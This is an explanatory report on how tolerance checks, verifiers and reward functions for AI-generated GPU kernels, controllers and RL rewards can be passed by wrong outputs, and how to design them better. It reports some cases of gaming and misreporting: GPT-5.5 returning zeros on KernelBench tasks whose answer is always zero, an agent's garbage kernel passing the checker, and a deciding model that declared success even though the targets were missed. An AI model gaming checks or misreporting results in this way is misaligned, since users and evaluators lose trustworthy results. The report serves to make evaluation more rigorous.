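Language models use softmax to turn scores into probabilities. The average probability across $N$ classes is $1/N$, which is about 0.00006 for 16,384 classes. If a checker sets both the absolute tolerance (atol) and the relative tolerance (rtol) to 0.001, an output that gives every class the same probability passes unless some true probability is more than about 17 times the average. An output of all zeros passes unless some true probability is more than about 16 times the average.

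Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a real example of this. The company's AI agent had to write a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, for a matrix multiplication followed by a softmax over 16,384 classes. The kernel requested 256 bytes more fast memory than the chip has. The chip's software launched it anyway, and it returned garbage in 0.02 milliseconds, apparently 104 times faster than the standard version. The garbage passed at a tolerance of 0.001. The team became suspicious only because the speed implied more arithmetic per second than the chip can do. They added a check that repeated runs give identical outputs, which catches random garbage but would not catch a kernel that always returns zeros.

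The evidence for that incident is Wafer's own account, but Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, prove that the same kind of failure occurs in a larger softmax task. Each row has 393,216 inputs between 0 and 1, so every $e^{x}$ is at least 1 and their sum is at least 393,216. No correct output can therefore exceed $e/393{,}216$, or about 0.000007. The checker's atol is 0.0001, so a kernel that fills the output with zeros always passes. The checker also accepted a kernel that skipped half the output positions and one that stored every value one place too far to the right.

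Even a much stricter default would not have helped. PyTorch, the software library that supplies the reference results, uses an atol of 0.00001 for 32-bit numbers in its own testing function, according to drisspg (2025). Every value in the softmax is smaller than that.

A check on the output as a whole does better. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up scientific code, requires

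$$\lVert y - r\rVert_2 \le \text{rtol}\cdot\lVert r\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. An all-zeros output has a relative error of 100% on this measure, however small the reference is. For the softmax with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, an output of equal shares has a relative error of about 28%. Both would fail at any sensible rtol. *HPCAgent-Bench* uses this test alongside the one for single values, because errors that are each small enough to pass can add up across the output.

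### How KernelBench changed its tasks

The larger softmax task comes from *KernelBench* (2025), a benchmark of 250 main tasks in which a model receives a PyTorch program and tries to write a faster GPU version. In the original tests, models produced a kernel faster than PyTorch's on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average. The checker ran both programs on five random inputs and accepted differences of up to 0.01 between their outputs.

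METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, by a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed 45 of the 250 tasks before using them. Its filters targeted three kinds of output:

- Some outputs lay entirely between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors and the tolerance can swamp the result.
- Some hardly changed when the random inputs changed, so a program could store one answer and reuse it.
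- Some were nearly uniform along one direction of the output array, which made them unrealistically easy to optimise.

One task took the mean of a softmax, which is always $1/N$ because its outputs sum to 1. Another computed relu(x − 2), which is zero for every input below 2. Averages over many numbers were a subtler case. The mean of 10,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.0029 around 0.5, so a program that always answers 0.5 would pass more than 99.9% of the time at a tolerance of 0.01. METR kept some tasks of this type by varying the inputs or the network weights more widely.

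*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) re-tested generated kernels with additional test cases and found that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%. The additional tests also covered faults other than tolerance, such as testing at only one array size.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how the benchmark's developers revised it in response. They repaired tasks whose outputs collapsed towards zero, reordered operations that cancelled each other out, and replaced only the tasks they could not fix. They kept some tasks that METR had flagged, reasoning that real programs contain large averages. They also added an optional mix of input distributions and a guide to calculating the fastest speed the hardware allows, which would have exposed Wafer's kernel.

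The revision enlarged many tasks to make their timings more reliable. This makes the tolerance less effective for a softmax, because longer rows have smaller values. Although the tolerance for 32-bit numbers is now 0.0001, a hundred times stricter than before, the softmax task still accepts zeros. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found three remaining tasks whose correct answer is zero for every input, so no tolerance can rule out code that simply returns zeros. One of them takes the maximum of each row and then subtracts the average of that single number. GPT-5.5 detected all three and returned zeros, with speedups of 34 to 235 times.

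### Correct programs that disagree

A tolerance that is too strict rejects correct work. Computers round every intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum, and fast GPU programs use their own order. For a sum of $N$ terms, the typical relative error is around $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, where $\varepsilon$ is about 0.00000012 for 32-bit numbers. With a million terms, that comes to 0.00012, which is above KernelBench's current tolerance. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the error from chains of such operations can reach 0.0006, so they use a tolerance of 0.001.

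The choice of tolerance also affects how good a model looks. When Zhang and colleagues tightened it from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's success rate on the simplest group of tasks fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speed relative to PyTorch rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The kernels had not changed; the average rose because the stricter test removed tasks with large sums, where the kernels happened to be slow.

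Martínez and Sorensen found five matrix-multiplication kernels that failed at a tolerance of 0.0001 and needed tolerances between 0.0007 and 0.0009. The kernels' programming language rounds inputs by default to speed up computation. All five passed with full precision switched on. A single tolerance of 0.0001 is therefore too loose for the softmax and too strict for these matrix products.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, measured how many mistakes such a check misses. They planted 10,303 faults in working kernels for 188 tasks and kept the 7,384 that at least one valid input could expose. At KernelBench's older tolerance of 0.01, the standard check missed 16.9% of them. It missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus in place of a minus, but 78.6% of precision faults. Most of the missed precision faults came from storing results as 16-bit numbers. Whether 16-bit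 storage is a fault depends on what the user needs, and Martínez and Sorensen treat a similar loss of precision as a defensible choice, so the 78.6% is best read as the share of precision losses, rather than mistakes, that the check misses.

Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 raised detection by 4.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 4.0 points gained from Zhang and colleagues' hidden test inputs. But Du and colleagues found two tasks that could not be judged using any tolerance near the benchmark's own. In one, the reference program's outputs in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic differ by up to 0.74, so the reference fails its own test.

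Some properties can be checked without a tolerance. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, checked 2,638 kernels that another system had accepted as correct, and 39.5% failed at least one of these checks. Most of the failures came from one check, which feeds in infinities and "not a number" values and requires the output to contain them in the same places as the reference. Without that check, the failure rate is 8.7%. These failures may not matter to a user whose inputs never contain such values, but in training a neural network, the values are often the first sign that something has gone wrong.

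Where a tolerance is necessary, there are two ways to set it from the calculation itself. Shah and Shrestha derive it from theory, as roughly $4\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ times the scale of the values. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, bases it on measured errors. The method runs a correct kernel many times, records the largest error in each run, and multiplies the 95th percentile of those errors by 1.5. For one 16-bit operation, this lowered the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.000023. Across seven faulty kernels, detection rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, with 20 false alarms in 1,882 correct cases. Sarkar wrote or selected the faults for testing, so the figures don't show how often models make them.

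A tighter tolerance also can't reveal a fault that the test inputs never trigger. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a faulty softmax that gave wrong answers for rows of 3 values and correct ones for rows of 256.

Setting a tolerance is harder for long calculations, because harmless errors can accumulate until they are as large as those caused by real faults. In tests for *MKEvolve* (2026), a system that generates kernels in parts, a tolerance of 0.001 on the final output of one neural-network block rejected every correct result. A tolerance of 0.01 accepted them but missed two of five planted bugs. *MKEvolve* therefore checks each intermediate result against a separate tolerance, calibrated on 20 correct runs.

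### A wide pass in a control benchmark

CoDyControlBench, the controller-design benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, sets its tolerances on the shape of a response. It has 132 simulated systems with one to six moving parts, some of which affect each other. The model writes a controller that should bring every part to a position of 5 in a five-second run. A run fails if any reading in the last second falls outside ±2% of the target, which is 4.9 to 5.1. It also fails if the output overshoots by more than 100%, which means a peak above 10. Runs that pass receive a score, where 0 is best:

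$$\text{Score} = -(2|e_{ss}| + 2M_p + T_d) - P_{osc}$$

Here $e_{ss}$ is the remaining error and $M_p$ the overshoot, both as fractions of the target. $T_d$ is the time taken to get halfway to the target, as a fraction of the run. $P_{osc}$ is a penalty of 5 for oscillating at the end.

A response that peaks at 9.9 passes. Under the same rule, a robot arm aimed at 50° could swing to 99°. The overshoot limit applies in only one direction, so an output that first dropped to −20 could also pass. An output that drifts steadily from 4.9 to 5.1 during the last second could pass too, even though it is about to leave the band.

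The oscillation penalty applies if the output reverses direction at least three times in the last half second and swings by at least 0.5% of the target from peak to trough. This catches fast ripples, but a regular oscillation slower than two cycles a second can't reverse three times in half a second, so it avoids the penalty even if it fills the whole band. For example, the standard second-order system with a damping ratio of 0.08 and a natural frequency of 12.4 radians per second peaks at 8.9. It oscillates nearly ten times during the run and is still swinging by almost 2% either way after four seconds, yet it avoids the oscillation penalty and scores about −1.6. A controller that settles promptly but leaves a rapid ripple between 4.985 and 5.015 loses 5 points, while one that peaks at 9.9 loses only 1.96 for the peak. The ripple may be worse for a delicate sensor, but the large swings are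 worse for a crane, so there the scoring ranks the two controllers in the wrong order.

With three attempts per task and the best passing one kept, success rates were as follows:

| Model | Passed | Average score of passing runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.8% | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4% | −0.77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.3% | −1.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.0% | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1% | −0.97 |
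| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.0% | −0.89 |

When models stopped at their first pass, GPT-5.5 still passed 91.7% of the time, but its average score worsened from −0.60 to −1.05, and Gemini's worsened from −0.77 to −1.66. Controllers that pass can therefore differ considerably in quality, and a model that stops as soon as it passes tends to deliver the worse ones.

The lower success rates depend heavily on where the tolerance band is set. On systems with four or more moving parts, only 0.2% of Qwen's controllers became unstable, while 68.3% settled too far from the target. For much smaller models, Zhou and colleagues widened the band to ±5% and allowed ten attempts, so those results aren't comparable with the ones in the table. They describe the criteria as a screen for feasibility, not a safety check, and leave sensor noise, disturbances and actuator limits to future work.

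### Working back from the physical need

The heater's tolerance should start from the temperature range the resin allows. With the hold at 80 °C, the part can be 1 °C too cool or 5 °C too hot. The 1 °C margin has to cover every difference between the simulated curve and the actual part. Suppose the thermometer can be wrong by 0.3 °C and the simulator by 0.4 °C. If both might err in the same direction every time, their errors add up to 0.7 °C and leave only 0.3 °C for the controller. If the errors are independent and vary from run to run, they combine to $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2}$, or 0.5 °C, and leave 0.5 °C.

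If the simulator can be wrong by 0.8 °C, the first case would leave no room for controller error. Moving the reference would help, but tightening the tolerance would not. A hold at 82 °C has 3 °C to spare on each side, so the controller could be off by up to 1.9 °C even with this simulator.

These figures limit the largest error during the hold, so they can't be used as RMSE tolerances. If one of 60 readings is off by 1 °C and the rest are perfect, the RMSE is $1/\sqrt{60}$, or about 0.13 °C. The RMSE tolerance would have to be that small to guarantee that no reading is off by more than 1 °C.

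Sensor noise makes such a tolerance unusable. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, a perfect run has an RMSE of about 0.3 °C and fails. Any tolerance near the noise level also rewards a search that fits the noise. Limits on single readings need a margin too, because every reading is another chance to fail. A limit of three standard deviations, or 0.9 °C, would reject a perfect run of 60 readings about 15% of the time.

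The tolerance also has to be stricter than the score of a trivial output. In the earlier example of the one-second pulse, a flat line had an RMSE of 0.316, so a tolerance of 0.35 would accept an output with no pulse at all. A convenient way to report this is a skill score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{output}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect output and 0 for one that does no better than the baseline. The baseline should be the best answer that ignores the task, such as zeros, the average of the reference, or the last known value repeated.

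A usable tolerance is therefore larger than the error of outputs known to be correct, and smaller than both the physical limit and the trivial score. Sometimes no such value exists, as with *MKEvolve*'s neural-network block. In that case the metric, the reference or the test inputs have to change. Even a well-chosen tolerance allows some error, and a strong search tends to exploit it. The same happens when programs search for mathematical constructions under slightly loose constraints.

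### How long a chaotic system can be matched

For some systems, the permitted error also has to depend on time. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, has three equations:

$$\dot x = 10(y-x) \qquad \dot y = x(28-z)-y \qquad \dot z = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

When two runs start almost identically, the difference between them grows on average roughly as $\delta_0 e^{0.906t}$, where $\delta_0$ is the initial difference. An initial difference of 0.001 reaches 1 after $\ln(1000)/0.906$, or about 7.6 time units. Making the starting values ten times more accurate delays this by only 2.5 time units. Ordinary 64-bit rounding errors, around $10^{-16}$, reach 1 after about 41 time units.

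Two correct programs that round differently will therefore give completely different results well before 100 time units. A checker that requires a match for that long would reject both, unless one reproduced the other's rounding errors exactly or copied the stored answers.

Past the horizon, squared error also favours the wrong output. In the Lorenz system, $x$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 7.9. A correct run that has diverged from the reference has an RMSE of about 11.2, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, because the two curves vary independently. A flat line at zero has an RMSE of about 7.9, so it scores better. Squared error blurred the weather forecasts in the same way, by favouring an average.

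It is better to require a close match over the first few time units, and after that a match in statistics that stay the same from one long run to another. These include the mean and spread of each variable, the share of time spent at each value, how strongly each value depends on earlier ones, and the growth rate of small errors, which is 0.906 here. A single statistic is too easy to satisfy. For example, shuffling the readings of a correct run into random order would leave the mean, the spread and the share of time at each value exactly right, but the result would no longer resemble any motion. Checking how strongly each value depends on earlier ones would reveal the error.

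Statistical targets need tolerances too, because any finite run gives only an estimate. We can set them by running a trusted simulator from several starting points and measuring how much its statistics vary between runs.

The horizon limits predictions and fixed schedules of actions. It doesn't apply to the heater, because small temperature errors shrink over time. A controller that keeps measuring and correcting can hold even a chaotic system near a chosen path.

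## Combining error with effort, safety and cost

Engineers rarely care only about error. The heater should also use little electricity, limit wear on its parts and never scorch the resin. Engineers usually combine such goals in a weighted sum, like the earlier heater penalty of one point per degree of RMSE and one per 0.1 kWh. The weights determine how much of one goal can be traded for another. Under that penalty, saving one kilowatt-hour offsets 10 °C of error. Designers seldom work out these trade-offs, but a search or a training run still acts on them.

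### From an error to a reward

RL maximises a reward, so some formula has to turn a small error into a high number. Here are three common shapes for a heater run with an RMSE of $e$ °C:

$$R_{\text{linear}} = \max\left(0,\ 1-\tfrac{e}{10}\right) \qquad R_{\text{exp}} = \exp\left(-\tfrac{e^2}{\sigma^2}\right),\ \sigma = 3 \qquad R_{\text{pass}} = \begin{cases}1 & e \le 2\\ 0 & e > 2\end{cases}$$

| Error (°C) | Linear with clipping | Exponential | Pass/fail |
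|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.996 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rewards are flat far from the target. Halving the error from 20 to 10 °C adds nothing, and only the linear reward rises much when the error falls from 10 to 5 °C. *BlinkMimic* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to copy recorded motions, reports that the exponential reward is steepest at an error of 0.71σ (2.1 °C for the heater). The slope falls to 30% of that peak at 1.58σ (4.7 °C) and to 3.5% at 2.24σ (6.7 °C). *BlinkMimic* avoids the flat region by having the policy output small corrections to the recorded motion, so that training begins close to the reference. *HuMBLE* (2026), another motion-copying system, adds a quadratic penalty to the exponential reward, so that large errors are still penalized heavily.

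When a language model writes whole schedules, RL compares the rewards of several outputs instead of following the reward's slope directly. If it standardises the rewards within each group, a tiny difference can affect training as much as a large one. The flatness of the exponential term still causes problems when the reward includes other terms. That term differs by less than 0.001 between a run that is 10 °C off and one that is 8 °C off, so a difference of 0.01 in an electricity term decides which run training favours.

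The exponential is also flat at the target. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a walking robot that crept forward whenever it was commanded to stand still. Its reward at speed $v$ was $\exp(-v^2/0.25)$, which is still 0.85 at 0.2 m/s. Drifting helped the robot because a slow step is easier to balance than standing. Near zero, this benefit grows in proportion to $v$ while the lost reward grows only as $v^2$, so some drift is always better than none. If the benefit were worth 1 point per m/s, the best speed would be about 0.13 m/s. Adding a penalty of 1.5 points per m/s, active only when the robot should stand, cut the measured drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. A squared-error penalty has the same weakness as the exponential, because its slope at zero is also zero.

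Researchers disagree about whether exponential or squared-error rewards produce better tracking. *ZEST* (2026), which trains robots on athletic movements, chose the exponential because it is bounded and stresses accuracy near the reference. *KinTwin* (2025), which reproduces human movement with simulated muscles, uses squared errors and cites earlier work that found them more precise. For small errors, the two are the same apart from a constant and a scale factor, so any difference in tracking must come from larger errors or from the weights.

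If penalties make the reward negative at every step, a robot that falls over at once loses fewer points over the run than one that walks imperfectly for a minute. *KinTwin* therefore adds a constant that keeps the reward generally positive, and *ZEST* adds a fixed reward for every step survived.

A pass/fail reward is the easiest to explain and audit, but it gives the learner little information. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, 96% of groups of four contain no pass, and a group with equal rewards produces no update. Learning also stops once every attempt passes, whether the error is 1.9 °C or 0.1 °C. Shou and colleagues avoided both problems by giving their small model a reward that kept a clear step between failing and passing gains and graded the outputs on either side of it.

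### What a hard landing costs in RocketBench

*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) describes RocketBench, a benchmark that connects language models to a flight simulator for amateur rockets, and gives its complete reward. In the target-altitude task, the model proposes a rocket design meant to reach 3,048 m (10,000 feet). The reward is a weighted sum of five terms, each between 0 and 1. The last column of the table and the comparisons that follow are this report's own calculations.

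| Term | Weight | Full marks | No marks | Change that costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0.50 | exactly 3,048 m | off by 3,048 m or more | 61 m |
| Landing speed | 0.15 | 0 m/s | 25 m/s or more | 1.7 m/s |
| Cost | 0.15 | $0 | $1,000 or more | $67 |
| Sideways drift | 0.10 | 0 m | 914 m or more | 91 m |
| Structure | 0.10 | holds | fails | (failure costs 0.10) |

Landing at 10 m/s instead of 5 m/s lowers the score by 0.15 × 5/25, or 0.03. Saving $200 raises it by the same amount, as does coming 183 m closer to the target altitude. A structural failure lowers the score by 0.10, as much as missing the target altitude by 610 m or spending an extra $667. The formula still counts the other four terms in full when the structure fails.

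The prompt describes a safe landing as one at less than 5 m/s, but the reward has no threshold there. Slowing from 5.1 to 4.9 m/s raises the reward by 0.0012, the same as slowing from 20.1 to 19.9 m/s. The deduction for impact speed stops growing above 25 m/s. Doubling the speed from 5 to 10 m/s only doubles the deduction but quadruples the impact energy, which grows with the square of the speed.

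Simonds reports these best scores, out of 100:

| Designer | Best score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B after RL | 79.98 |
| Human with several years of university rocketry | 76.57 |
| Claude 3.7, prompted for 30 rounds | 75.73 |

Simonds reports only these total scores, not the landing speeds or whether the structures held. Very different rockets can get the same total. A rocket that hits the altitude exactly, costs $400, drifts 93 m, lands at 5 m/s and breaks up on the way scores 79.98. A rocket with the same altitude, cost and drift that stays intact but lands at 21.7 m/s also scores 79.98. Nothing suggests that the winning design was either of these, but either would be consistent with its score. The feedback that Simonds lists for the prompted models covers altitude, structure and cost, but not landing speed.

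Low scores are just as hard to interpret. A $200 rocket that never left the ground would earn nothing for altitude but full marks for structure, drift and landing. If the simulator accepted it, it would score 47 in total, more than the 44.27 scored by the human's first attempt.

The simulator's predictions of peak altitude were off by less than 2% in comparisons with real flights, which for this target means up to 61 m, or one point out of 100. The human's lead over Claude was 0.84 points, which is within that error, so it doesn't show whose rocket would fly better. The trained model's lead of 3.41 points is larger than the error, but a $227 saving or a 5.7 m/s difference in landing speed would be worth as many points, so the lead need not reflect better flying. The human was also one person with ten attempts, while the training run used about 3,000 simulations.

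Simonds chose the weights by judgement, to resemble the scoring of real competitions. Weights like these may do little harm when used to rank student teams, because the teams' rockets also have to satisfy people on the launch site, but a program that searches thousands of designs for the highest total has no such check.

### Prices under risk

A single simulated flight either breaks the rocket or doesn't, but real designs fail with some probability, and a weighted sum trades that probability against the other terms. In RocketBench, saving $200 offsets a 30-percentage-point increase in the chance of structural failure, because the added risk lowers the expected score by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 and the saving raises it by the same amount.

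Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this kind of calculation into a general test. It takes three outcomes: a failure $A$, a safe default $B$ and a success $C$. The reward's indifference point is the probability of success $p$ at which gambling is worth exactly as much as the default:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

Here $G$ is the total reward of an outcome. Suppose a car earns 100 points for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −900 for a crash. The two sides are equal at $p = 0.9$, so driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked for any driver who crashes on fewer than one trip in ten. The crash penalty would have to be about ten million points to lower that threshold to one trip in 100,000.

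Knox and colleagues applied the test to published rewards for self-driving research. Of the nine they could evaluate, seven gave a car that crashed halfway to its destination more points than a car that stayed parked. They also roughly estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States crashes. A driver who crashed 2,000 times as often would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

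A practical argument for mild penalties is that when a learner still drives badly, its best response to a huge penalty may be never to move, which stops it learning. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but point out that a penalty suited to a beginner would be wrong for a competent driver. They suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also propose expressing driving rewards in money. People outside the project could then recognise a wrong price, although using money wouldn't make the prices right.

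### Quantities with no price

Outcomes that a reward leaves out don't affect its value, as Knox and colleagues point out. Suppose the resin heater runs through a relay that lasts for 100,000 switchings. A controller that switches once a minute wears the relay out after about 1,670 one-hour runs, while one that switches every ten seconds wears it out after about 280. If the faster switching lowers the RMSE from 0.5 to 0.4 °C, a reward based on error alone always ranks the faster controller higher.

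*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) trained an RL controller to follow a changing target temperature in a small greenhouse in Norway. The greenhouse is an acrylic box about half a metre wide, with a live plant, a 100-watt heater and a fan that draws in cooler air. The reward counted only error, and the controller left the fan on almost throughout, so the heater had to run continuously against it. The controller still looked good on a plot of temperature, because its curve was smoother than those of the other controllers.

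A second version of the reward deducted 0.5 points for each step with the fan on and 0.1 for each step at full heat. The controller then used the fan only for cooling and tracked the target somewhat less accurately. The reward also deducted the absolute error plus half the squared error, so one step of fan use reduced the reward as much as an error of 0.41 °C. The thermometer was accurate only to ±0.5 °C, so it could not reliably detect an error that small.

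Penalizing effort can also discourage necessary work. The same experiments included model predictive control, a standard method that simulates several steps ahead and picks the plan that scores best. When the use of either device was penalized, this method sometimes heated too little to keep up with the target. The waste in the first experiment came from running the heater and the fan together, and a penalty on that combination alone would have left ordinary heating unpenalized.

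### Asking a language model to spare the fan

When a language model is the controller, an engineer can describe the trade-off in the prompt in plain words. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) had GPT-4o run the same greenhouse. At each step it received the current, target and outside temperatures and chose the heater power and whether to run the fan. One prompt stressed matching the target temperature exactly, while the other put minimizing fan use first and accuracy second. Some versions of the controller could also look up earlier experiments or test settings on a predictive model before choosing.

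Every version used the fan less under the second prompt, and several also used less heat. The versions without a predictive model changed little because they had already used the fan sparingly. The versions with a predictive model cut back more, and their errors grew whenever the target temperature fell, because the fan did most of the cooling. No version was best at both accuracy and economy.

The experiment shows that a sentence can shift the balance without reprogramming, which Rasheed and colleagues see as attractive for operators. But the sentence doesn't specify how much temperature error to accept for a given reduction in fan use. Read literally, it means the model should never use the fan, however hot the box gets, because the minimum fan use is zero. How far the model departs from that reading depends on the model, and the tradeoff it makes isn't written down anywhere for people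 to look up.

In one published log, the model had to raise the temperature from 27 to 30 °C. Its predictive tool estimated 30.08 °C for full heat and 28.93 °C for 80% heat, both without the fan. The model chose 80%, which is described in the log as the setting closest to 30 °C. It said that full heat might overshoot the target and require cooling at the next step. This could be caution about using the fan or a mistake. With a numerical cost function, anyone could have calculated which setting was better.

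### Effort measured but not limited

Narimani and Emami (2025), in *AgenticControl*, give language models several targets at once. One model proposes controller settings, a simulator tests them, a second model comments on the results and a third decides when to stop. The user sets limits on mean squared error, settling time and overshoot. The simulator also reports control effort, the total size of the control signal over the run, and how often the error changes sign, but the user sets no target for either. (The score that Zhou and colleagues use for controller design has no effort term at all.)

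A measured quantity needs a limit, as two tests in the logs show. In a test with a motor, changing the setting over 27 attempts varied the mean squared error by only 1.3% but the control effort by a factor of 2.5. In a test of a ball on a tilting beam, with sensor noise and disturbances, a controller met all three targets while its error changed sign 691 times. Its control effort was 1,422, compared with 255 for the final controller in the test without noise. The noise and disturbances probably account for some of the sign changes and some of the extra effort. The model that decided whether the controller had succeeded mentioned the oscillation and the effort, but declared success because the "primary metrics" were met.

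The motor test ended with a different fault. After 27 attempts the deciding model again returned a verdict of success, although the final settings missed all three targets. The mean squared error was 0.9104 against a limit of 0.9, the settling time was 3.79 seconds against 3, and the overshoot was 10.4% against 10%. The model's instructions reserved success for runs that met every target, and its reply included a statement that this run had not. It stopped because further attempts seemed unlikely to help, which is a sensible reason to stop, but the log records the test as completed successfully. Checking the three limits in ordinary code would have prevented this.

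### Weights, limits and priorities

A weighted sum gives every output, including bad ones, a score, so a search always has a direction to move in. It also allows sensible compromises, such as accepting a slightly larger error for a large saving.

A weighted sum of penalties cannot select some compromises, whatever the weights. For example, one heater schedule might have a penalty of 0 for error and 10 for electricity, a second 10 for error and 0 for electricity, and a third 6 for each. With a weight of $w$ on error and $1-w$ on electricity, their totals are $10(1-w)$, $10w$ and 6. One of the first two totals is always 5 or less, so the balanced schedule never has the lowest total. A limit of 7 on each penalty would select it by ruling out the other two.

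Adding the terms also loses information that training could use. Simonds trained with GRPO, a common RL method that standardises total rewards within a group of answers to the same prompt. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that GRPO can't distinguish answers with the same total, whatever the trade-off inside it. The rocket that breaks up and the one that lands at 21.7 m/s would therefore receive the same update. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that standardising can also hide differences between totals. When there are two pass/fail goals and one of two answers meets neither, the standardised rewards are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer meets one goal or both.

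Liu and colleagues standardise each reward separately before adding them, which doubles the second pair to −1.41 and 1.41. In their tests on mathematics problems with a length limit, this raised accuracy on a set of competition problems by up to 6.3% over GRPO and kept more answers short.

For physical targets, standardising each term separately has a drawback, because it changes how the terms trade off against each other. Suppose a group of rocket designs has standard deviations of 300 m in altitude and $20 in cost. With RocketBench's weights, a $20 saving is worth 90 m of altitude after separate standardising, compared with 18 m under the published formula. The trade-off would also differ from group to group, so nobody could state it in advance.

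A hard limit prevents a quantity from being traded against others. If the checker rejects every design that lands above 5 m/s, no saving can make up for a faster landing. A penalty has the same effect only if it is larger than everything else a design can add to its score. In RocketBench, the penalty for structural failure is 0.10, and it would have to exceed 0.90, the combined weight of the other terms.

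*From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses limits of this kind. A language model turns a request into numerical limits, and a mathematical solver then searches only among controllers that satisfy them. If the user wants the system to settle within $T$ seconds, every part of the response has to decay at least as fast as $e^{-3.9t/T}$, which reaches 2% of its starting value at time $T$. Within that limit, the solver minimises the worst amplification of disturbances. On 14 benchmark systems, the median decay rate was 120% of the required rate, compared with 70% when the solver minimised amplification without the decay limit.

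Li and colleagues found that minimising the amplification too far could spoil the response over time, so after a failed test their program sets a floor on the amplification the solver can choose. The program found a stable controller for all 14 systems with the floor and for 86% without it. The guarantee applies only to the mathematical model of the system and doesn't cover overshoot, which the program measures but doesn't limit. If no controller satisfies the limits, a language model may relax them and try again. The final certificate then applies to the relaxed limits, so the user has to compare them with the original request.

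Limits cause two other problems. First, like any pass/fail reward, they can leave a learner with nothing to learn from. In *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write controllers for simulated robots, and a controller below the required level scores zero. In one task, a one-legged robot has to cover 18 m and collect at least 3,179 points, 10% below the score of an existing RL solution. A controller that collects 3,178 points scores zero, as does one that falls over at once. The agents can cope because they see how their controllers perform on practice runs before submitting one. Second, a search tends to end right at a limit, so any tolerance, such as a landing speed limit of 5 m/s, needs a margin for the simulator's errors.

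Ranking priorities avoids setting an exchange rate between goals. The program compares outputs on the most important goal and uses the next one only to break ties. With continuous quantities, exact ties almost never occur, so a strict ranking in practice ignores every goal after the first. The second greenhouse prompt has this problem if the model follows it literally.

When one goal is much easier than another, a model tends to pursue the easy goal almost regardless of the weights. For such cases, Liu and colleagues recommend rewarding the lesser goal only once the main goal has reached a set level. In their experiments, models trained this way did better on the main goal than models trained with a larger weight on it. For the rocket, the reward could include the other four terms only if the structure holds and the landing is slower than 5 m/s. Early in training, when few designs meet both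 conditions, a small graded reward for slower landings would still be necessary.

Whether to use a limit or a weighted sum depends on the quantity. Limits should rule out scorching, structural failure and unsafe speeds, because no amount of saving makes up for them. Designers can then compare the remaining designs using a weighted sum of electricity, wear and small errors, provided that someone has calculated the trade-offs implied by the weights and finds them acceptable.

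### Rewards written by language models

Language models can also write the reward. The best-known early system was Eureka, which NVIDIA published in 2023. Eureka had GPT-4 write several reward functions as code, trained a simulated robot with each using RL, and had GPT-4 revise the best ones based on training statistics. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that the results matched human experts on 83% of 29 tasks but required many complete training runs.

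The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes a related system, Text2Reward, which uses human comments to refine its rewards and matched or beat expert-written rewards on most of 17 tasks. *RF-Agent* (2026) replaces Eureka's evolutionary search with a tree search. Eureka's feedback consists of the mean, minimum and maximum of each reward component, while *RDA* (2026) has a model visually inspect the robot's recorded movements. This can reveal failures that no reward component measures, such as an awkward gait that scores well.

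These systems choose weights and shapes automatically, but they inherit the problems of both. *RDA* reran Eureka with a prompt that requires the model to scale each reward component to between 0 and 1, multiply it by a weight and add the results. Failing a goal can therefore lower the reward by no more than that goal's weight, just as the penalty for structural failure is capped in RocketBench.

They also don't decide what counts as success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls it a serious limitation that Eureka can't define good performance by itself. In the original experiments, people wrote a fitness function for each task, and the search kept the rewards that did best on it. Keeping the fitness function separate from the rewards was also a safeguard. Knox and colleagues warn against tuning a reward by trial and error until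 the behaviour looks right, which all eight research groups that described their process to them had done. They make an exception for tuning extra rewards that only help the learner, as long as the true measure of success stays separate and fixed.

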